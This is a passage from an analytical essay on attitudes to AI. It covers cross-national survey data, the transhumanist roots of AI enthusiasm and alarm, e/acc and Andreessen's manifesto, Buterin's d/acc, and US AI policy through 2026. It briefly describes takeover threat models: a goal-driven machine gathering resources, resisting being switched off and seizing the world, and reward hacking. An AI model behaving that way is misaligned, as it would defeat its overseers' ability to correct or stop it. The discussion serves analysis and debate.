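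Zhang and Johnson don't break down the fear of AI taking control by country, so it isn't clear whether optimistic Nigerians share it with pessimistic Canadians. In *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, Chen (2026) reports that more than 90% of respondents believed AI will transform the world. If hope and alarm both come from believing that AI will be powerful, that belief has to be more specific than expecting AI to transform the world, which almost everyone does.

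### Machines that kill without human control

Questions about military AI are a more concrete test, because people can say how much control they would hand over. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed people in China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

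That last system was the least popular use in every country, including China. People in all nine countries also preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones. The gap was smaller in China and Taiwan than in Europe, and overall support for military AI was higher in China and Taiwan.

Taiwan's result resembles China's even though Taiwan is a democracy that the Chinese government threatens, which makes it harder to attribute the Chinese result to censorship or state messaging. A shared habit of giving high ratings could explain some of the resemblance, since scores near the top of a scale leave less room for a gap. Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. That fits Thompson's argument that the important divisions are within societies.

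Strong Western opposition to autonomous killing in principle also doesn't guarantee strong opposition to a particular machine. Britons agreed strongly, at 6.13 out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet they rated the automatic defence system at 3.89, close to neutral. In the other eight countries, the average was on the approving side of the midpoint. Describing the system as defensive may have increased approval.

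Fear of AI also doesn't always lead people to want less of it. Jungherr and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. One explanation is that people who think AI is dangerous expect rival states to use it, and so want their own army to have it too. Another is that some people see AI as important, and rate both its promise and its dangers highly. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but if the first is, public alarm is less likely to produce restraint.

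### Whether hopeful countries want less safety

The next table shows Ipsos' 2026 optimism figures alongside Lundgren and Tallberg's results for four of the countries that both surveys cover.

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preference for safety over innovation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 85% | 5.59 | Not significant |
| India | 80% | 4.77 | Modest |
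| United States | 38% | 5.40 | Strong |
| Britain | 38% | 5.54 | Strong |

Optimism barely predicts support for regulation here, since the two optimistic countries are at opposite ends of the range. But people in more optimistic countries do put less weight on safety when they have to choose. Likewise, individuals who saw AI as an opportunity had a weaker preference for safety than those who saw it as a risk.

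People can be optimistic and still want safety, but optimists seem willing to give up less for it. This only partly supports the dismissal hypothesis, because optimists don't, on average, reject rules.

Income may also explain the difference between countries. China and India are poorer than Britain and the United States, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there may care more about growth driven by technology. A comparison of so few countries cannot show whether optimism itself weakens the demand for safety or whether the wish for growth produces both the optimism and the weaker demand.

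In the United States, where people are worried about AI, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are also optimistic about scientific advances from AI but want its development slowed, though not stopped.

### What pollsters haven't asked in China

Jungherr and colleagues asked Chinese and Western respondents the same question about existential threats from unchecked AI, but the question has serious limits for comparing countries. Respondents had to say whether they agreed with a statement, so those who tend to agree with statements in general can seem more worried than they are. The question also leaves "existential threats" undefined. And it covers only "unchecked" AI, so someone who is sure the government will keep AI in check can agree and still feel safe.

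Other questions about catastrophe have no Chinese counterpart in the big international polls. YouGov's ranking of the causes of extinction covered only Western countries, and Public First did not poll in China, as Chen notes. No pollster seems to have asked comparable samples of the Chinese and Western public:

- how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction, and how soon;
- whether they expect people to lose the ability to correct or stop advanced AI;
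- whether governments should slow or halt the development of the most capable systems;
- whether they would accept slower growth, or falling behind a rival country, in return for safer AI.

Comparing a Chinese poll with a separate Western one won't fill these gaps, because answers about catastrophe depend so much on how the question is worded. In Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, agreement averages 62% for questions on concern about superintelligence and loss of control, 49% for concern about extinction or catastrophe, and 28% for a smaller group of questions on how people perceive the risk of extinction. Differences that large between questions could easily hide a difference between countries or be mistaken for one.

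The last question on the list would be the most informative. A conjoint experiment could ask people in both countries to choose between faster AI development and a delay for safety testing, while varying whether the rival country also has to wait. Because people could pick only one option, a habit of agreeing with everything could not inflate support for both. Fear of giving a politically unwelcome answer could still distort the Chinese results, but less than if pollsters asked people directly whether they approve of their government's plans.

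## Transhumanism as a source of both AI enthusiasm and AI alarm

The second hypothesis is that hope and alarm about AI both come from the belief that it could become very powerful. Surveys reveal little about where people got that belief. The history of transhumanism is a better test, because a small group of people wrote down what they expected from superhuman machines decades before anyone could build them. Some of them later changed their minds in print.

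### From Fedorov to the singularity

The oldest branch of transhumanism is Russian. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's "common task" was to defeat death through science and bring every past generation back to life. People would also have to settle other worlds to make room for the revived dead. Later writers named this outlook cosmism. Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian who saw resurrection as a duty the living owe to their ancestors, and his plan did not involve machines that could outthink people.

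Western transhumanists mostly trace their ideas elsewhere. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) starts with the Epic of Gilgamesh, passes through the Enlightenment and never mentions Fedorov. It does include early examples of both hope and alarm. In 1923 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. A year later the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that without more kindness in the world, technology would mainly help people harm one another.

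The biologist Julian Huxley supplied the name in 1957. He wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", and suggested "transhumanism" for this belief.

Intelligent machines became part of transhumanist thought through the idea of a technological singularity, a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In 1965, I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for it, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Its successors would do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Bostrom's history ends the quotation there, but Good's sentence goes on to add the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how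 to keep it under control".

Good opened that paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction", though he still expected the machine to be enormously powerful.

Later writers also disagreed about the outcome. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted the singularity would come in 2045, was far more optimistic. He expected people to merge with machines and turn the universe's "dumb" matter into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", a line Émile Torres quotes in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

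### The Extropians

Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, turned these ideas into a movement. He and Tom Morrow started *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. More's principles included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", a libertarian idea that he later replaced with "open society".

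The institute's email list probably mattered more than its principles. Bostrom recalls that its regulars included the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg. Torres says in Tech Won't Save Us' *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley* that Bostrom also came into contact with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel through the list. Yudkowsky became the best-known person warning that AI will kill everyone, while Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and tried to build it.

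In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, hoping to build a more academically respectable movement without the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings.

### How enthusiasts came to warn about AI

Organised worry in transhumanist circles began with nanotechnology rather than AI. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which proposed machines that build things molecule by molecule. He believed such machines were possible and could cure disease and ageing but also produce vast arsenals, so that year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for them.

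In 2002 Bostrom generalized the worry into the concept of existential risk, which covers any outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His paper appeared in the transhumanist association's journal, which had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The second half of the definition also reflects its transhumanist origins. A humanity that lived comfortably for a billion years but never developed much further could count as a catastrophe, which makes sense only to someone who expects a great deal from the future.

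Yudkowsky's change was sharper. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, recalls his father saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read a book by Jerry Pournelle that answered people who feared famine and nuclear power. By the late 1990s he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and he had an argument for ignoring the danger:

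- If moral truths exist, a superintelligence will probably discover them and act on them.
- If they don't exist, a world in which AI kills everyone is no worse than this one.

Either way, he concluded, he should build it. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for that purpose.

In the early 2000s he gave up the first step. A machine could understand what people call good without acting on it, because its actions depend on its goals. If it were as powerful as he expected, a mistake in those goals could be fatal. By 2004, as Bostrom describes, he was arguing that simple rules such as Isaac Asimov's "three laws of robotics" would have deadly side effects. He wanted a machine to work out what people would choose if they were better informed, and then act on that.

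Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) is one of a series of essays about this period of his life. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, commented on it. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence and Legg would soon try to build it, but they were still reading the same blog.

Yudkowsky's confidence might also come partly from temperament. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* credits him with developing many of the first arguments about AI risk, but argues that he has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at every stage of his career. If that's right, he kept both his certainty and his belief in powerful machines when he changed his mind.

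Bostrom took the argument to a much wider audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. For example, a machine told to make paperclips might take over the world to make more of them.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that Bostrom openly rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about how near superintelligence is and relies on expert surveys instead. It suggests that believers in the singularity may have been overrepresented in those surveys. This is a reasonable suspicion, since one of the groups surveyed was made up of AGI conference attendees, but the effect on the dates was modest. The median respondent in that group gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, compared with 2050 among the highly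 cited AI researchers who replied.

Bostrom remained hopeful about technology despite his fears. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, a book about how people might find meaning once technology has solved their practical problems.

### Where the two sides part

Enthusiasts and alarmists in this tradition agree on a surprising amount. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* compares Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause in AI research, with Andreessen, who thinks delay costs lives. Both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan likens them to Republicans and Democrats: a medieval peasant would first notice that both parties believe in elections.

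The belief that the whole future is at stake can support either haste or caution. Bostrom weighed the two in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If space could hold vast numbers of happy people, each year's delay in settling it means an enormous number of lives are never lived, which is a reason to hurry. Reducing the risk of extinction can still justify a long delay. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, and one extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose the same amount in expectation, so it would be worth waiting up to 10 million years to remove one percentage point of risk.

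The calculation favours waiting only if waiting makes people safer, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether it does. Someone who thinks AI will turn out well by default sees almost no risk for waiting to remove, so only the harm from delay is left.

Goertzel took the optimistic side in his 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. Goertzel, who had been the institute's director of research, replied that even if a mind picked at random would be dangerous, engineers design the minds they build and can teach them.

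Transhumanists' attitudes to AI also depend on how fast they expect it to progress. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson expected many systems to improve together by sharing innovations, which would leave no single machine able to take over. The book of their debate also includes Hanson's post "We Agree: Get Froze", about having one's body preserved after death. Both men accepted this unusual transhumanist practice but still disagreed about AI, because their dispute was about economics and engineering.

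### The TESCREAL argument

Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru see a single bundle of ideologies behind both AI enthusiasm and AI alarm. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, which tries to improve how people reason. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. "Cosmism" refers more to Goertzel's modern version, which involves merging with machines and uploading minds, than to Fedorov's.

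Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's 2024 argument that the movements share members, rich donors and a story with both a paradise and an apocalypse. Gebru and Torres also argue that the movements grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children, and still hold the same discriminatory attitudes. Their clearest link is Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom doesn't mention this when he introduces Huxley in his history.

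Gebru and Torres also argue that building AGI is unsafe from the start, because engineers can test a system built for a definite job but can't design proper tests for one meant to do everything. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, adds that AGI developers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for harm they already cause. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends this criticism to AI companies' safety frameworks, which it says are shaped by a calculus of catastrophic harms. It treats NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", as an exception.

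The critics are right about the overlap, as the Extropian email list shows, but they go wrong when they treat it as one ideology. Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever. Torres' definition also varies. In Truthdig, a "TESCREAList" is first someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later anyone "linked to more than one" of its ideologies. Under the second definition, an effective altruist who reads LessWrong might count, whatever they think about immortality. Torres has since said that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals don't count.

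James Hughes and Eli Sennesh go further and call the argument a conspiracy theory that ignores the progressive wing of each movement. They were still making this case in 2025, in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* Hughes has a stake in the dispute because he helped run the World Transhumanist Association, but his own politics support his point. Hughes advocates a "democratic transhumanism" in which governments regulate new technologies for safety, while the early Extropians wanted governments not to interfere. Even researchers who are critical of AGI find less unity than Gebru and Torres do. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) shows that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions.

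The TESCREAL label is therefore useful for tracing who influenced whom, but it doesn't show whether someone wants to build superintelligence or ban it. People outside the bundle can also want a ban; Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. The link to eugenics is a fair reason to distrust transhumanist ideas about intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether the movement's warnings about AI are correct.

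### Russia and China

Russian cosmism predates California's Extropians, and Russia later had transhumanists of its own. In 2011 the businessman Dmitry Itskov launched the 2045 Initiative, which aimed to move human minds into artificial bodies by 2045. Kurzweil spoke at its 2013 congress in New York. Russian transhumanism also produced alarm about AI. Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist, writes about both life extension and AI catastrophe, and has translated work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In his case at least, the ideas about AI risk came from English-language authors, with little from Fedorov.

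The political scientist Juliette Faure has described how conservative intellectuals in the Izborsky Club now promote cosmism as a national alternative to Western transhumanism. A desire for power explains official interest in AI more simply than cosmism does. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. These scattered cases are thin evidence about Russian debate as a whole. They show that transhumanists brought arguments about AI to Russia, but not that those arguments influenced officials.

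There is even less evidence for China. Bostrom mentions the country once, in reference to Taoists who sought physical immortality. The nearest Chinese counterpart to Fedorov may be Kang Youwei, a reformer who died in 1927 and imagined a "Great Unity" without nations or families. But superhuman machines weren't central to Kang's vision either.

China did have direct contact with Western transhumanism. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis ran an artificial brain laboratory at Xiamen University until 2010. His book *The Artilect War* (2005) predicts a war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. Goertzel worked with the Xiamen laboratory, and the AGI conference series he helped start met in Beijing in 2013. Chinese publishers also translated Kurzweil and Bostrom.

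Contact alone doesn't show influence. Better evidence would be Chinese scientists or officials citing these authors when they first raised loss of control of AI, or a Chinese transhumanist movement with its own members and money. Counting local branches wouldn't settle the question, because a branch could have very few members. In 2005 the World Transhumanist Association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, an average of fewer than 30 per country.

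### Alarm without transhumanism

This history strongly supports the second hypothesis for a small elite. Good and Yudkowsky each moved from hope to alarm while still believing in very powerful machines, so differences in nationality or upbringing can't explain the change. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds that longtermism can likewise motivate warnings about extinction or make AGI seem necessary for humanity's future.

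But transhumanism wasn't the only source of alarm about AI. Alan Turing suggested in 1951, six years before Huxley's essay, that people should eventually expect machines to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Like Good, both expected that machines could become very capable.

The field that followed also relies less on transhumanist ideas. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but says that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned their concerns into a technical research agenda. One of its five problems is "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. An engineer can work on this problem without holding any view about posthumans or space colonization.

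The examples are also a biased sample. Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are famous partly because they wrote about the dangers of AI, so their stories can't show how many other transhumanists stayed optimistic. These stories also don't explain public worry about AI, which is often about jobs.

In comparisons between countries, belief in powerful AI matters more than the transhumanist tradition. The tradition helps explain why people in California and Britain were arguing about superintelligence long before it looked close. Scientists elsewhere could come to the same hopes and fears later, just by watching AI systems improve.

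## American accelerationism and the public reaction to it

*The Californian Ideology*, a 1995 essay by the British media theorists Barbrook and Cameron, described a faith in information technology that extended beyond transhumanists to the wider West Coast. Believers expected it to make everybody "both hip and rich". Barbrook and Cameron thought this faith had united old enemies. In May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippies occupying a park in Berkeley, and one man died. By the 1990s, free-market conservatives and the hippies' heirs shared a magazine, *Wired*, and a belief that technology would deliver what they wanted.

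The radicals expected computer networks to produce an "electronic agora", where everyone could speak without censorship, while the conservatives expected an "electronic marketplace" of free entrepreneurs. Both thought the networks would weaken big government, so they never had to resolve this difference.

Barbrook and Cameron objected mainly on historical grounds. The federal government paid for most of the internet's development in its first twenty years, and defence contracts enriched Silicon Valley. When Japanese companies threatened to take over the American microchip market, California's libertarian executives joined a state-sponsored cartel.

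The essay is a polemic, and Barbrook and Cameron didn't measure how many programmers or executives thought this way. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023), in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, note that critics of Silicon Valley have used "Californian Ideology" as a buzzword for almost 30 years, and ask what it means. But the combination the essay describes, dislike of government rules and reliance on government help, is easy to find in American AI policy today.

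### From Nick Land to e/acc

Accelerationism has a darker origin. The British philosopher Nick Land traces it to Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who asked in 1972 whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the market or "accelerate the process". Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) contrasts this process with a thermostat, which keeps a room's temperature steady by correcting every change. Under capitalism, trade and industry stimulate each other, so each change produces a bigger one. Land thinks that nobody controls this growth, that it has no purpose beyond itself, and that mankind is only its "temporary host".

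E/acc kept the runaway growth and made it good news. A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, and Forbes later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Two months after the announcement, Beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gave it a foundation in physics:

- Matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up, and living things are especially good at this.
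- Intelligence helps living things find more energy, so the universe favours futures with more intelligence in them.
- Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whoever can use them.
- Civilisation is too complex for anyone to control from the top, so people should let it adapt and help it speed up.

Verdon calls this following the "will of the universe". A footnote credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The notes also express no particular loyalty to biological life, which Verdon sees as a difference from transhumanism.

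The argument is weakest where it moves from what physics makes likely to what people should want. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body will supply nutrients to younger organisms. The universe may well "favour" that outcome, but that is no reason to withhold treatment. The fourth claim is more serious, since planners often do misjudge new technologies. But markets rely on people learning from failure, which would be impossible after human extinction.

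Some writers from the older accelerationist tradition disown effective accelerationism (e/acc). Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), for example, treats accelerationism as a form of revolutionary feeling and criticizes e/acc for removing the revolution from it.

E/acc spread well beyond people interested in thermodynamics. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, among the people e/acc attracted. Many in the industry felt that outsiders had turned against them after the 2016 election. In March 2023, more than a thousand people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. E/acc appealed to technologists who were dismayed that their own colleagues had joined the critics.

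The New Atlantis reports that Verdon and another founder of the movement, who calls himself Bayeslord, repeatedly said they supported efforts to align AI with human welfare. They objected to letting fear determine how fast the technology develops.

### Andreessen's argument

E/acc reached a much larger audience through Andreessen. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen (2023) named Land, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the movement's "patron saints". But he reversed Land's conclusion, writing that the machine of markets and technology "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology.

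Andreessen argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that the first two are running into limits. He thinks markets are the best way to develop technology because prices reveal what people want, which no planner can know. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to society. In his view, AI matters more than other inventions because it is a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He therefore argues that slowing it down means letting people die, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

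Nuclear power is his best example. He argues that the "Precautionary Principle", the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, prevented the large-scale use of reactors. If he's right, caution also harmed people, including those who breathed smoke from the coal plants that ran instead.

The manifesto barely addresses whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Andreessen includes "existential risk" in a list of enemy ideas, many of which he traces to Communism, and he attributes fear of technology to resentment. He had argued against the risk itself four months earlier in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no evolved drive to survive or dominate. That argument addresses the worry, but the paperclip-making machine in Bostrom's thought experiment would be dangerous even without evolved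 drives.

Andreessen also denies being a utopian. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, with good reason. In the manifesto, Andreessen hopes for 50 billion people on Earth, and then more on other planets, with physical goods as cheap as pencils.

Calling a delay in AI "murder" is justified only if one already knows that the delay won't make AI safer. At Bostrom's rate of 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI would end all of those deaths the moment it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 55 million more deaths. But about 8.2 billion people are alive now, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.7 percentage points would save about 57 million lives in expectation. On these assumptions, a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk by at least that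 much, even without counting future generations.

### Buterin's defensive version

The best reply to Andreessen came from Vitalik Buterin, an optimist who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) accepts much of Andreessen's case. He thinks delaying most technologies by even a decade does great harm, and points out that the rise in life expectancy over the past century far outweighed the deaths from both world wars. He also thinks American regulators approve drugs too slowly.

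But he doesn't believe progress fixes its own problems unless people choose its direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after people who worried about the climate spent decades funding research.

Buterin also thinks AI is unlike earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours. A hostile superintelligence might kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war or a pandemic would leave survivors to rebuild. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10% on average. If that estimate is roughly right, the year's delay in the calculation above would need to remove only about a tenth of the danger to be worthwhile.

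Buterin's alternative is "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for defence. He wants developers to speed up technologies that make attacks harder, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and to be wary of those that help attackers. He prefers this to putting a small group in charge of AI. In nine social media polls, he asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by one group with a ten-year head start. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. His followers don't represent any country's population, but it's striking that a cryptocurrency founder's followers chose delay.

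In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) praises Buterin's essay for combining ideas that often seem to be in tension. The essay also had practical effects. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, promoted a programme for founders of defensive technology companies, with an option for the organisers to invest $250,000 in each company.

D/acc is less convincing on superintelligence. Many tools serve both attackers and defenders, since a program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first. Buterin admits that better defences don't settle what happens once AI is far more capable than people. He tentatively proposes that humans merge with machines through brain implants and perhaps uploaded minds, but that may well take longer than building the AI.

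### Influence on policy

Federal policy in 2025 closely resembled the manifesto. On the day he took office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results. In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned that large companies might ask for safety rules to keep out competitors.

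In June the Commerce Department changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in 2023, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which aimed for "global dominance" in AI and proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules.

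None of this proves that officials got their ideas from e/acc. Republicans opposed business regulation long before 2022, and a speech that resembles the manifesto could come from the same older tradition. The evidence for direct influence is mostly about people:

- Andreessen backed Trump in 2024 and helped the incoming administration find staff.
- Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI.
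- The venture capitalist David Sacks became Trump's "AI and crypto czar" and was one of three officials who signed the Action Plan.
- Vance spoke at a conference held by Andreessen's firm in March 2025, where he called himself a "proud member of both tribes", meaning techno-optimists and populists.

These links show that investors who shared Andreessen's outlook had access and helped write policy, but not that the manifesto changed anyone's mind. Krishnan, for example, had contacts in more than one camp. Buterin thanks him for comments on *My techno-optimism*, alongside Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

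Sacks's reasons differ from Verdon's. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong because no company's model had improved itself and left the others far behind. He dismissed the danger because he saw no runaway progress, whereas e/acc supporters look forward to such progress. This supports the idea that alarm depends on believing AI will become very powerful, and it suggests that some of the administration's optimism rested on doubting that it would.

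The renamed institute also kept many of its duties, including testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Action Plan called for more research into how AI systems work and how to control them. The administration dropped the word "safety" and treated the most serious risks as national security issues.

The Senate also went against the investors in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. A month later Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who wanted strict rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later gave $20 million to an opposing group. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

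### Rivalry with China

Fear of China could explain much of this without any philosophy. Trump has declared that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Biden also wanted to keep the technology away from adversaries, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). His administration restricted chip exports to China in 2022, when e/acc was a few months old.

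Rivalry probably explains why both administrations wanted to lead in AI, but party, donors and advisers better explain why only one of them saw safety rules as an obstacle. Biden faced the same competitor and still required safety reports. Competition with Japan once led Silicon Valley to accept more government involvement, so a foreign rival doesn't always lead to deregulation.

The public is less keen on the race than either president. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 Americans in June 2026, and only 43% thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. That share was 26% among adults under 30 and 56% among those aged 65 and over, and 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. More respondents thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%).

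### The public reaction

Americans became more negative about AI as their government became more enthusiastic about it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 39% of respondents said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Another 9% said it does more good than harm, and most of the rest said it does equal amounts of both.

| Gallup's question | 2025 | 2026 |
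| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does more harm than good, all adults | 31% | 39% |
| AI does more harm than good, ages 18–29 | 36% | 47% |
| AI will reduce US jobs in the next 10 years | 73% | 79% |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% | 27% |

In 2023, 40% of Americans already saw more harm than good in AI, so the rise doesn't make them more hostile than ever. The change among adults under 30 is newer. The share of them who see more harm than good has risen by 20 percentage points in two years, from 27% in 2024. The share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. Familiarity with AI increased in every age group, so ignorance of the technology probably doesn't explain these changes.

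Voters also sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC had counted 41 such measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

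Those votes are good evidence that people will resist data centers near their homes, but poor evidence of their views on catastrophic risk, because someone can oppose a data center for its noise without having any view on superintelligence. The votes also probably took place where residents were already angry.

On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. That could partly reflect which party each group backed in a bad year for Republicans, but the industry's spending still didn't produce a Congress friendly to it.

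### The calls to slow down in 2026

Some of the people building AI had long been both hopeful and afraid. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared AI to a shape in a dark bedroom that many people want to believe is only a pile of clothes on a chair. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) insists that it is a real creature, and that anyone who denies this is "guaranteed to lose". Sacks responded by accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering, meaning that it was stoking fear to shape rules to suit itself.

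In 2026 this worry became much more widespread within the companies. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies released a joint statement (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The list of signatories on the *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) website later grew to 1,171. It includes senior staff such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

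The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. News reports made this request sound stronger than it was. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Someone could sign because they wanted an immediate slowdown or because they wanted the option in an emergency. The signatories explained their request by saying that no company or country can risk slowing down alone.

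Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
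3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

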